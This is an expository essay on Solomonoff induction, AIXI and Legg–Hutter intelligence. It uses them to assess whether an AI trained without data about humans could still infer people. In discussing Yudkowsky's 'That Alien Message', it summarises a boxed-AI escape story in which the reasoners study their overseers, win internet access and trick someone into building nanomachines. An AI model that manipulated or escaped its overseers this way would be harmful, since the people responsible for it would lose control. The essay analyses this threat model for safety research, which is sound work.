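# Solomonoff induction and AIXI as models of what a superintelligent system could infer

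## The question and the terms it needs

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition of a perfect predictor. This predictor has unlimited computing power, considers every pattern a computer program could produce, and gives the most weight to the simplest ones that fit what it has seen. AIXI is an agent that uses this predictor to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Nobody can run either of them, but people still cite them in arguments about AI safety because they seem to set the limit on what any intelligence could infer from a given set of data.

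That limit matters for a safety proposal from some researchers, who would train a powerful AI system only on mathematics, physics or engineering so that it has no working model of the people it might otherwise deceive. The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would infer what people are like from that material.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for building AI systems without human models, by which they mean, roughly, whatever a system has learned about human preferences, judgement or behaviour. Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data and inspect the designs. If the system knows nothing about people, a design's looking good is decent evidence that it is good. If the system has learned what people approve of, it may simply have become skilled at producing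 designs that look good, and the inspection is no longer an independent check. They also worry that a system with an accurate psychological model of people differs only slightly in design from one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a small bug could be very harmful. They admit that human models are hard to avoid, because it is unclear how to direct a system to useful work when it has no idea what anybody wants, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it.

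Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this idea into a training plan called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and would use transparency tools (methods for reading a network's internal workings) to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. The hope is that such a system could fold proteins or design nanotechnology but would be much less able to trick its operators. Hubinger acknowledges two weaknesses. A model that considers only its own sandbox could still build other models that reason about the world outside it. And a system whose safety depends on never reasoning about people cannot help align the next system with people's wishes, so the plan could speed up technology in general without advancing alignment.

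Nobody seems yet to have trained a powerful general system this way, but developers have removed single topics from training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, describes language models whose makers filtered risky biological information out of the training text. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting safeguards were harder to tamper with and that overall performance did not noticeably suffer. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers filtered out text about AI itself, using a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other documents from the same collection. People still appear throughout both sets of text. *Walrus* (2025), by McCabe, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, describes a model pretrained on nineteen kinds of physical simulation, from astrophysics to classical fluids. That data contains no people, but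 the model only predicts how fluid-like matter moves. Even a single topic is difficult to remove completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that developers can hardly be sure of having removed every instance of harmful material from datasets of the size they now use.

Suppose somebody did finish it and trained a highly capable restricted system, meaning one whose makers deliberately kept data about humans out of its training. Whether the system would stay ignorant of humans depends on how we picture the reasoner. An inducer is anything that predicts further observations from past ones, and its environment is the process that generates those observations. One picture is of an ideal inducer, which weighs every computable hypothesis by the rules of probability and has unlimited computing power, so only its data limit what it can infer. On that picture the remark about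 puzzles looks very bad for the proposals, since an ideal inducer would make full use of any trace of people in the training data. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* takes a similar view, claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

The other picture is of a trained network with finite memory and time. It makes inferences in whatever ways training happened to instil, and it starts from assumptions that its designers built in, sometimes without noticing. Its data could contain a trace of humanity that it never uses. It is easy to switch from one picture to the other in the middle of an argument, and noticing the switch requires some vocabulary.

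### Bayes' rule and bits of evidence

Suppose a restricted system trains on a file of physics exercises. Its makers have removed all the words and converted every quantity to binary. Two hypotheses concern the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in the exercises. One, "Tens", is that whoever set the exercises likes multiples of ten and uses them half the time. The other, "Flat", is that the numbers are spread evenly across the range, so one in ten is a multiple of ten.

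The probability that an inducer gives a hypothesis before it sees the data is its prior. The probability it gives afterwards is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The posterior probability of a hypothesis H given data D is the prior probability of H times the probability of D under H, divided by the overall probability of the data, P(D). When two hypotheses are compared, P(D) cancels, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the probabilities of D under the two hypotheses.

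Suppose the inducer starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against Tens, and the first number in the file is 400. A multiple of ten has a probability of 1/2 under Tens and 1/10 under Flat, so the odds against Tens fall by a factor of 5, to about 205 to 1.

Logarithms to base 2 make this calculation easier, because they turn the multiplications into additions, and each unit, one bit of evidence, doubles the odds. The prior odds were 10 bits against Tens. The number 400 supplied log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, in its favour. If the next number is 437, Tens loses about 0.85 of a bit, because a number that is not a multiple of ten has probability 1/2 under Tens and 9/10 under Flat. When Tens is true, the average net gain is 0.74 of a bit per number. Fourteen numbers, half of them multiples of ten, therefore bring the odds to slightly better than even, and twenty-eight in the same proportion bring them to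 nearly 1,600 to 1 in favour.

However, evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis only if its prior is above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so an inducer that gave Tens a prior of exactly zero would still give it a probability of zero after a million exercises.

The same arithmetic measures how well a predictor is doing. Log loss is the number of bits of surprise in an observation, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. A predictor that believes Flat has a log loss of 3.32 bits when the number is a multiple of ten and 0.15 bits when it isn't. A predictor that believes Tens has a log loss of exactly 1 bit in both cases. The differences between the two predictors' losses are the evidence figures given two paragraphs ago.

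If Tens is true, then, the believer in Flat loses 1.74 bits per number on average where 1 bit was unavoidable. The excess, 0.74, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the true probabilities P and the predictor's probabilities Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It is zero only when the predictor has the probabilities exactly right, and it is infinite when the predictor has ruled out something that can in fact happen.

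The figure 0.74 is both the rate at which evidence for Tens accumulates and the added loss from not believing it. A fact about the exercise-setters that barely helps to predict the exercises is therefore slow to learn, and missing it adds little loss. The slowness is no great obstacle for an inducer with endless data and computation, but it might be for a network that gains only a small reduction in log loss from learning the fact.

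### Programs and their lengths

In the example, somebody had to think of the hypotheses Tens and Flat and decide how much weight to give each. An ideal inducer needs a complete set of hypotheses and a prior that nobody has tailored to the case at hand, and computer programs provide both.

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, consisting of a finite table of rules that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of it at the start of the tape, much as a laptop can run an emulator for an old games console. The description and any input together form a string of bits, and this string is a program. Tens is a short program that reports a probability of 1/2 for multiples of ten. A simulation of the weather, or of a planet with people on it, is also a program. When hypotheses are written as programs,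 their complexity can be measured by their length.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a tiny K, because one line of code can print it. For a record of a million fair coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly not much shorter than one that contains the whole record and prints it. This is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings, so most long strings have no short description. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself.

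All of this assumes a fixed programming language, or equivalently a fixed universal machine. Changing the language changes K, but only by a limited amount. For example, a Lisp interpreter written in Python can run any Lisp program, so the shortest Python program for a string is at most as long as the shortest Lisp program plus the interpreter. The interpreter's length is the same for every string, but it can be large compared with the string of interest, so a statement about K means little unless the language is specified.

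A universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight and, in the standard version, halves the weight for each additional bit of program. For the weights to add up to no more than one, the programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. This prior could be one source of odds such as 1,024 to 1, since it puts Tens exactly 10 bits behind Flat if Tens takes ten more bits to write down.

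K measures the length of a program, not its running time. A program of a few hundred bits can run for longer than the Sun will last before it prints its output, and that output is still simple by this measure.

### Three questions

Enough exercises will settle, for practical purposes, whether their authors liked multiples of ten, but not why. Authors with ten fingers and authors with ten tentacles could produce identical files. When two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, each observation provides zero bits of evidence for one over the other, so neither more intelligence nor a longer file of the same kind helps to distinguish them.

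An ideal inducer's conclusions may go well beyond what the data determine, and they may be wrong. Where the data don't decide between two programs, the inducer's prior still favors the shorter one, and which one is shorter can depend on the programming language.

What a machine can infer depends partly on what it can compute. The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine whether White can force a win. A reasoner with unlimited computation that knew the rules would know the answer, but a machine that played out every possible game to find it would never finish. A bounded inducer, one with finite time and memory, is similarly unable to work out much of what its data imply. A trained network may also never have been trained to look for those implications.

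A recent exchange shows how easily these get mixed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a position paper that argues for restricting what AI systems know and control, responds to the objection that a superintelligence could infer the missing knowledge from what it already has, without new experiments. That is a claim about something close to an ideal inducer. Part of the paper's reply concerns data. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, but the prediction became knowledge only when experimenters detected the particle in 2012. Another part concerns computation, since mathematics can do without experiments but searching for proofs takes time. Both points are fair, but they don't address the case that most worries the objector, in which the existing data already suffice and the machine is fast enough to use them. The paper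 also includes a computational model of the effects of restrictions, but its authors acknowledge that the model omits the creation of knowledge by reasoning alone, which is the point in dispute.

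## What Solomonoff induction and AIXI are, and what is proved about them

People who claim that a superintelligence could work out whatever its makers withheld usually rely, knowingly or not, on an ideal inducer from the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff, one of the independent inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, wanted to predict a sequence of bits one at a time, knowing only that some computer program could have produced it. He defined his solution using only a universal machine and a fair coin.

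### Prediction from random programs

Toss the coin again and again and write the results on the machine's tape, so that the machine runs whatever program the tosses happen to spell. It reads the tape from left to right, prints as it goes, and never erases what it has printed. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), since each further bit halves the chance. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

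M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares a one-line program in the language C that prints 1s for ever with a program for the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long. Random tosses are far more likely to spell the first, so M gives much more weight to an endless run of 1s than to π.

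The inducer calculates the probability that a 1 comes next after a string x as M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end. In effect, this discards every program that contradicts the data and averages the predictions of the others according to their weights.

Suppose a small machine has only four programs that print anything. Ones is 3 bits long and prints 1 forever. Alternate is 4 bits long and repeats 10. Triple is 5 bits long and repeats 110. Copy is 6 bits long and prints the bits that come after it on the tape, which are random because they come from coin tosses. The table gives the four programs' weights, in sixty-fourths, as the bits 1, 1, 0 and 1 arrive.

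| Program | Length | Start | After 1 | After 11 | After 110 | After 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Triple | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Total | | 15 | 14.5 | 10.25 | 2.125 | 2.0625 |
| Probability that the next bit is 1 | | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The second 1 eliminates Alternate. Ones then has 8 of the remaining 10.25 units of weight, so the inducer assigns a probability of 0.79 to another 1. The next bit is 0, which carries 2.27 bits of surprise and eliminates Ones. After the fourth bit, Triple has 97% of the weight. Copy is never eliminated, because a coin can produce any sequence, but its weight halves with every bit.

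The starting weights add up to only 15/64 because this machine outputs nothing on every other tape. Full universal machines also have programs that output nothing, so the probabilities in M add up to less than one, and the inducer has to rescale them to add up to one.

Copy also points to a second way of writing the predictor. Any string of tosses can follow its six bits, and all the tapes that begin with Copy together contribute to M(x) exactly 1/64 times the probability that a fair coin would produce x. They amount to a single hypothesis, that the source is a fair coin, with a prior of 1/64. Ones is a hypothesis too, and gives probability 1 to a single sequence. Grouping programs by the environment they describe turns the sum over programs into a mixture of environments:

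ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)

Here ν is an environment, ν(x) is the probability that its output begins with x, and K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, which includes all the computable ones. As data come in, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them well.

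Legg reports that M and ξ always lie within a constant factor of each other. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes them exactly equal by weighting each environment by the probability that random coin tosses produce any description of it, whatever its length. A drawback is that the weights then depend more heavily on the choice of machine.

### Dominance and the error bound

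No term in the mixture is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For any environment μ in the mixture and any string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

This is dominance, and the main theorem about Solomonoff's predictor follows from it in a few lines. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a statement about log loss:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the mixture's total surprise at the string x. It can exceed the total surprise of somebody who believed μ from the start by K(μ) bits at most, however long the string is. In the toy example, a believer in Triple is never surprised. The mixture's surprise comes to 2.86 bits after four observations, and if the pattern 110 continues for ever it will never pass 2.91. (Without the rescaling, the limit would be 5 bits, the length of Triple.)

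*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that the inequality holds on every sequence and against every predictor in the mixture, even if μ is not true. The ideal inducer therefore does as well in total as whichever predictor best suits the data, apart from that fixed handicap.

Now suppose that μ really does generate the data. Averaged over the sequences that μ might produce, the mixture's extra log loss on the first n bits is the KL divergence between μ and ξ on strings of that length. Dominance keeps it at or below K(μ) for every n. This divergence is also the sum of the expected divergences at each single step, by a rule much like the one that lets surprises add up. And at each step, the squared distance between two sets of probabilities is at most ln 2, about 0.693, times their divergence in bits. Putting these facts together gives the theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978:

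Σ E[ Σ (μ(a | past) − ξ(a | past))² ] ≤ ln 2 × K(μ)

The outer sum runs over all time, the inner sum over the symbols a that could come next, and E is the average over pasts that μ might produce. Li and Teng (2026) state the result in this form in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. For an environment with K = 1,000 bits, the total expected squared error over all time is at most about 693. Legg's version counts the error in the probability of only one of the two possible bits, so its constant is half as large and the bound would be about 347.

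If the environment fully determines the next bit and the inducer gives it a probability of one half, the squared error for that step is 0.5. A total error of 693 is therefore equivalent to 1,386 such steps. Log loss gives a tighter limit on the number of wrong predictions. Whenever the inducer predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of one half or less, which adds at least one bit of log loss. In a deterministic environment with K = 1,000, the total log loss is at most 1,000 bits, so the inducer can make at most 1,000 wrong predictions in an infinite sequence.

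Chance makes wrong bets unavoidable, and then a small squared error does not translate so directly into a count of mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* treats that count as a separate question. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a bound that covers it. If a predictor that knows μ makes L mistakes on average, the universal predictor makes at most

2 ln 2 × K(μ) + 2 √(L × ln 2 × K(μ))

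more. With K = 1,000 and a million unavoidable mistakes, the excess is at most about 54,000, or roughly 5%. The excess can keep growing for ever, but only with the square root of L, so its share of the total shrinks towards nothing.

Simplicity plays a smaller part in the proof than popular accounts suggest. The proof still works if any other positive weight replaces 2^(−K(μ)), with minus the logarithm of the new weight in place of K(μ). Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains the predictor's success and that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, adds little to the explanation. But Lang presents Cole Wyeth's argument that, among all weightings that a program can approximate from below, Solomonoff's is the best up to a constant factor, for every environment at once. That is a good reason to choose Solomonoff's weights for a universal predictor, but it is not evidence that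 the world is simple, and the error bound does not require the world to be simple.

### When the errors come, and what they leave undecided

The bound caps the total surprise at K(μ) bits but does not limit when it occurs. Consider an environment that prints 1s for the first 10^100 places and 0s from then on. Its program is only a little longer than the program for endless 1s, because 10^100 has a short description. The ideal inducer will predict 1s with growing confidence for 10^100 steps and then be badly wrong. This is consistent with the theorem because the surprise at the switch fits under the cap however late it comes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) bounds the errors still to come by the complexity of the environment given the data so far, plus a term that grows if those data are untypical of the environment. Informative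 data can therefore make the remaining bound much smaller than the original one. But an inducer cannot check that its data were informative in this sense without already knowing μ.

The guarantee is also of little use until the amount of data is large enough relative to K. Suppose that a file of 1,000 bits comes from a deterministic environment with K = 1,000. A predictor that always gave 0 and 1 a probability of one half each would have a total squared error of 500, which is within the 693 that the theorem allows. The theorem therefore does not establish that the ideal inducer does any better than this predictor on that file. It may do much better, but showing this would require a separate argument about the file.

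K may be very large for real observations. Lang notes that a hypothesis must reproduce one observer's exact data, so it has to describe both the universe and the observer's place in it. If the shortest program for some stream of observations were a billion bits long, the bound on squared error would be 693 million. The ideal inducer would still converge eventually, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that it would do so within a given training set.

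The theorem guarantees convergence only for predictions. The ideal inducer can predict perfectly while forever dividing its belief among programs that agree about everything it will observe, such as those for the ten-fingered and the ten-tentacled exercise-setters. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that a restricted system would learn about people therefore has to show that facts about people affect the data the system sees.

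### AIXI

Solomonoff's inducer cannot influence the sequence that it predicts. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter extended the theory to agents that act, and called the result AIXI. At each step the agent sends an action a to its environment and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In step k, AIXI chooses

a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the dots stand for alternating choices and averages over every step up to m.

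The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that, given the agent's actions, reproduces the history so far and then continues with one imagined future of observations and rewards. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in Solomonoff's prior, but with the actions as an extra input. The bracket holds the total reward in that imagined future, from the present step to a final step m, the horizon. Each of the remaining Σ signs averages over what the environment might send back at one step, and each max picks the best action given everything the agent would have seen by then. The argmax at the far left returns the action to take now. The agent takes it, receives a real observation and reward, and repeats the calculation.

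Legg illustrates the set-up with a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 3/4 to fair coins and 1/4 to a pair of double-headed ones. Guessing one head earns 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.375 dollars on average. Guessing two earns 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1, or about 0.44. An AIXI-like agent playing a single round would guess two heads, even though it thinks fair coins are three times as likely, because it maximises its average winnings over all its hypotheses rather than acting only on the most probable one.

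Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 at every step with one that earns 0.1 for ninety steps while it explores and 1 at every step thereafter. After 100 steps the first agent leads 50 to 19, but after 1,000 the second leads 919 to 500. Which is better depends on how much one cares about later rewards, which the theory of induction does not determine.

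AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all environments with Solomonoff's weights. This follows from its definition, since AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that average. In a particular environment, however, other agents can do far better. Hutter's example is a choice between two doors, one leading to maximum reward for ever and the other to none, with no way back. An agent built for that environment opens the right door. AIXI has to guess, as does any agent without inside information, because there is a second environment in which the doors are exchanged.

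Even when mistakes are reversible, learning by acting can be exponentially slower than learning by watching. In another of Legg's examples, an agent faces N buttons, one of which gives a reward whenever the agent presses it. Specifying the right button takes about log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million buttons, but no agent can do better than trying them one by one, which takes about half a million presses on average. A predictor in a deterministic environment with K = 20 would make at most 20 wrong predictions, because each one reveals the correct bit, whereas a failed press rules out only one button. Hutter accepts that for acting agents there are no useful bounds that depend on K alone.

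Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that, over the full class of environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always repeats the same action. A more useful theorem covers narrower classes. If some agent eventually learns to do as well as possible in every environment in a class, then so does the version of AIXI whose mixture covers exactly that class. The theorem does not bound how long this learning takes.

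AIXI's predictions approach the truth for the actions it takes. But as Hutter points out, choosing well also requires accurate predictions about the actions it doesn't take, and these need not improve. For example, if AIXI never opens one of two doors, it may always be wrong about what is behind that door.

### Scoring agents on every computable task

The average that AIXI maximises can also serve as a score for other agents. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which develops an earlier ordering of agents by Hutter into a numerical measure. They wanted to formalise the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The Legg–Hutter intelligence of a policy π, a complete rule for choosing actions, is

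Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, on a scale that keeps it finite, and the sum covers all computable environments. An agent that plays only chess collects full reward in the environments that amount to chess and little elsewhere, so its score is low. A less brilliant agent that copes with thousands of simple tasks may score much higher.

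AIXI has the highest possible score, but only because the measure and the agent use the same average. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy has maximal Legg–Hutter intelligence exactly when it maximises expected reward under the prior. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that it is intelligent in the ordinary sense. That conclusion requires accepting the measure first, which some people do not. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The measure is also difficult to use in practice because no program can compute the exact score, so Legg and Veness (2011) devised an approximate test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

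The agent with the lowest Legg–Hutter score uses the same mixture of environments as AIXI, but to earn as little reward as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls it AIXI's twin sister. Given the same history, it would assign the same probabilities to every hypothesis as AIXI, which has the highest score. A Legg–Hutter score is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent knows.

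For a restricted system, the question is what it could know, so the relevant part of AIXI is the sum over programs at the right of the formula. That sum determines what an ideal reasoner with given data would believe about people. The rest of the formula describes planning, which matters here mainly because an agent that acts can influence what data it gets next. AIXI would seek out informative data whenever it expected them to raise its later reward. A system that trains on a fixed file of physics exercises cannot do this during training, so the relevant result for it is Solomonoff's theorem, which is much stronger than any known for AIXI in general.

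### AIXI as an upper limit

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers including Legg and Hutter, gives these definitions a prominent role in thinking about future AI. It describes a continuum of machine intelligence on which artificial general intelligence (AGI) has roughly the ability of a median human, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. The report places AIXI at the end of this continuum, above ASI in both general capability and data efficiency, which is how much a system can learn from a given amount of data. It aims to bound superintelligence from above, as a complement to extrapolating upwards from current systems. It uses the Legg–Hutter score loosely, as formal support for the existence of the continuum, and does not try to calculate any agent's place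 on it.

No computer can run AIXI, so real systems could at best approach it from below. AIXI has the highest expected reward on average under Solomonoff's prior, but this does not make it the best agent in each environment. Similarly, the report claims that Solomonoff induction is data-efficient in the sense that it has the lowest cumulative prediction error on average over all computable environments. A more specialised learning method may beat it on a particular set of benchmarks, although the report argues that AIXI would eventually do better as the set became broad enough, given the same training data. The report also concedes that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to work in ours.

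That concession matters for claims about what a superintelligence could infer about people, because people belong to one particular world. The ideal's "maximum" data efficiency does not limit how fast other systems could learn about them. Dominance does guarantee that the ideal's extra surprise, compared with any computable predictor, never exceeds the length of that predictor's shortest program. But that program may be long. A predictor that started with ten million bits of accurate human psychology could stay as much as ten million bits ahead of the ideal inducer on text that people wrote, and on a small data set the ideal might never catch up.

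## The argument that an ideal reasoner could infer humans from little data

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (May 2008) is a story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, with timing that makes sense only from Earth. In a month and a half they deliver 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and cryptographers find that the bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell, and spend years trying to work out what it means. Their best theory is that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second grid arrives ten years later and fits the theory, and from the fifth grid on, each new one looks almost exactly as they expect.

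The senders turn out to be running humanity as a simulation, and they think far more slowly than the humans do. The humans work out the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick someone in the senders' world into mixing the ingredients for the first nanomachines. The humans in the story stand for an AI in a box, and the senders stand for us.

People in the story infer physics from very little data, but they need much more to understand the senders' psychology. They first watch thousands of years of frames in which tentacled creatures move objects and make signs to try to teach them the word "rock", and the two sides then exchange messages. A restricted system would have neither the frames nor the messages, at least during training.

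Midway through the story, Yudkowsky draws the moral that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame. He adds that it would perhaps rank behind Newtonian mechanics, and that the first frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. He is claiming that the reasoner would take general relativity seriously, though it might believe a different theory. A summary in the rerun of *That Alien Message* is more modest about the physics, and describes a large team of human experts deducing something like Galileo's law of constant acceleration from one or two frames.

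Taken literally, the claim is trivially true of an ideal inducer. Solomonoff's mixture contains every computable theory, right or wrong, so general relativity is under consideration before the first frame arrives. The claim is interesting only if it means that general relativity would have enough weight to affect what the reasoner predicts or does.

Yudkowsky's later dialogue, *Solomonoff induction: Intro Dialogue*, supplies most of the reasoning behind the claim. Put together with the story, it gives an argument with four premises:

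1. The laws of nature are short programs.
2. A few images contain more bits than those programs.
3. An ideal inducer gives most of its weight to short programs that fit its data.
4. Once it has the laws, it can use the data to work out where in the universe the data came from, and who made it.

The apple claim depends only on the first three, but the conclusion that a restricted system would discover people also depends on the fourth.

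### How short the laws are

A character in the dialogue puts the laws of physics at "a few kilobytes". The relevant measure is the length of a program, and differential equations are easy to program. The laws seem more complicated because people need years of study to understand them. Hutter takes a similar view on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he describes general relativity and the standard model of particle physics as simple, elegant theories that are computable but very hard to compute. Few critics dispute that the laws are simple in this sense. The physicist blogger titotal, who wrote the most detailed attack on the apple claim, agrees that they are not that complicated to write down.

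But much shorter laws than Newton's also fit a falling apple. One is that everything accelerates downwards at a fixed rate. Another is that the camera is on a spaceship with its engines running. Newton's theory says that masses attract each other, so to explain the apple's fall it needs an unseen mass about 10^25 times as great as the apple's. As titotal points out, Occam's razor counts against this when the alternatives need nothing off-screen. Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against Newton, since neither visibly moves towards the other.

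Some of titotal's readers replied that general relativity might be as short as Newton's theory, or shorter, for a reasoner that already had the mathematics of curved spaces. They also objected to judging a theory by how easy it is to simulate. The second objection is right in that Solomonoff's prior ignores running time. But a program that predicts pixels must include code to solve the theory's equations, however slowly, and that code adds to the program's length.

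The first point depends on the choice of programming language and on how much there is to explain. When one theory explains many different phenomena, a single program can replace a long list of separate rules, and this can easily save more length than the theory adds. Einstein had Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and a large body of experiments to reconcile with gravity, but three frames of an apple contain very little to unify.

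### How much of an image is evidence

One frame from the webcam in the dialogue has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 32 bits each, or about 66 million bits. Three frames come to about 25 megabytes, thousands of times the dialogue's estimate for the laws of physics. The second premise is therefore true as stated, but it is about raw bits. A frame of pure static also has 66 million bits, and none of them would help anyone discover gravity. titotal makes the same point with the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on.

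A simple calculation shows roughly how much evidence there is about falling. Suppose the picture covers a height of two metres and the camera takes 60 frames a second. Each pixel is a little under two millimetres high. Gravity makes the apple fall 2.7 millimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, which is about one and a half pixels. An ideal inducer could detect that difference, but three frames give only one value for the acceleration, so it would need a fourth to check whether the acceleration was constant.

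The evidence for Newton's inverse-square law is much weaker. Gravity at the top of the picture is weaker than at the bottom by less than one part in a million, which would change that shift of one and a half pixels by about a millionth of a pixel. The attraction between two apples is no easier to see. The gravity between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion still holds.) A light breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. To measure such an attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts.

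General relativity differs from Newton's theory by even less in everyday conditions. Astronomers found the difference in Mercury's orbit, where it amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century, and in starlight passing close to the Sun during an eclipse.

titotal does allow that the first few frames would be very informative. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre would move further than those near its edge, and some would disappear on one side while new ones appeared on the other. That is a strong hint of a solid object in three dimensions. The returns then diminish quickly, because frame 2,001 looks much as the first 2,000 would lead anyone to expect.

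Yudkowsky accepts limits of this kind. According to *That Alien Message*, one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version. Yudkowsky objects when people hear that there is a bound and assume it must be a reasonable-looking quantity on the scale they are used to. The objection is fair, but it does not show where the limit lies in a given case.

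### A budget in bits

The length of a law trades off against the evidence for it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a simple law takes 200 bits to write down and a better one takes 1,000. Before any data arrive, the odds against the longer law are 2^800 to 1, a number with 241 digits. Suppose also that the longer law predicts slightly better, so that each frame gives an average of 0.01 bits of evidence for it.

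| Frames seen | Time at 60 frames a second | Evidence for the longer law | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 bits | 2^800 to 1 against |
| 3 | 0.05 seconds | 0.03 bits | about 2^800 to 1 against |
| 3,600 | 1 minute | 36 bits | 2^764 to 1 against |
| 80,000 | 22 minutes | 800 bits | even |
| 81,000 | 22.5 minutes | 810 bits | 1,024 to 1 in favour |

On these figures, three frames provide almost no evidence for the longer law, but half an hour of video, adding a little evidence at a time, is enough to overcome its 241-digit handicap. This partly supports both sides of the argument.

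The result depends heavily on how much evidence each observation provides. In one of the dialogue's examples, the data are an even mixture of 0s and 1s, and a predictor that expects a 1 with 99% confidence at every step starts 200 bits ahead of a sensible rival. It loses about two bits per observation, so its lead is gone in less than two seconds. If the advantage in the table were a millionth of a bit per frame instead of a hundredth, the longer law would need 800 million frames, or about five months of continuous video, to catch up. If the camera could not register the difference, the longer law would never catch up.

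The table also leaves out variations on the simple law, all of which an ideal inducer considers. One of them adds a 50-bit correction term and gains the same 0.01 bits per frame as the 1,000-bit law. This corrected law would overtake the original after 5,000 frames, and the 1,000-bit law would remain 750 bits behind it for as long as the correction worked equally well. The longer law would come out ahead only if the data were varied enough that the simple one required hundreds of bits of corrections. An hour of falling apples would probably not be that varied, but an hour that also showed the night sky, a magnet and a candle might be.

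### From laws to pixels

The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of Solomonoff induction, so most of the argument is about which short programs fit. To produce a picture, a program has to specify the apple, the light, the camera, the camera's position and the video file format as well as a law of gravity. Readers who discussed the claim noticed that these extra parts could easily be longer than the law, and that Solomonoff's prior penalizes every bit equally. The prior would give more weight to a law that was 800 bits longer if that law shortened the description of the camera by 801 bits. One reader therefore expected AIXI to favour laws that are more complicated than Newton's but have a simpler link to the pixels.

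Others thought about a megabyte would cover the extra parts, which would be small compared with a few seconds of video. Nobody has calculated the figure, and I doubt anybody could with much confidence.

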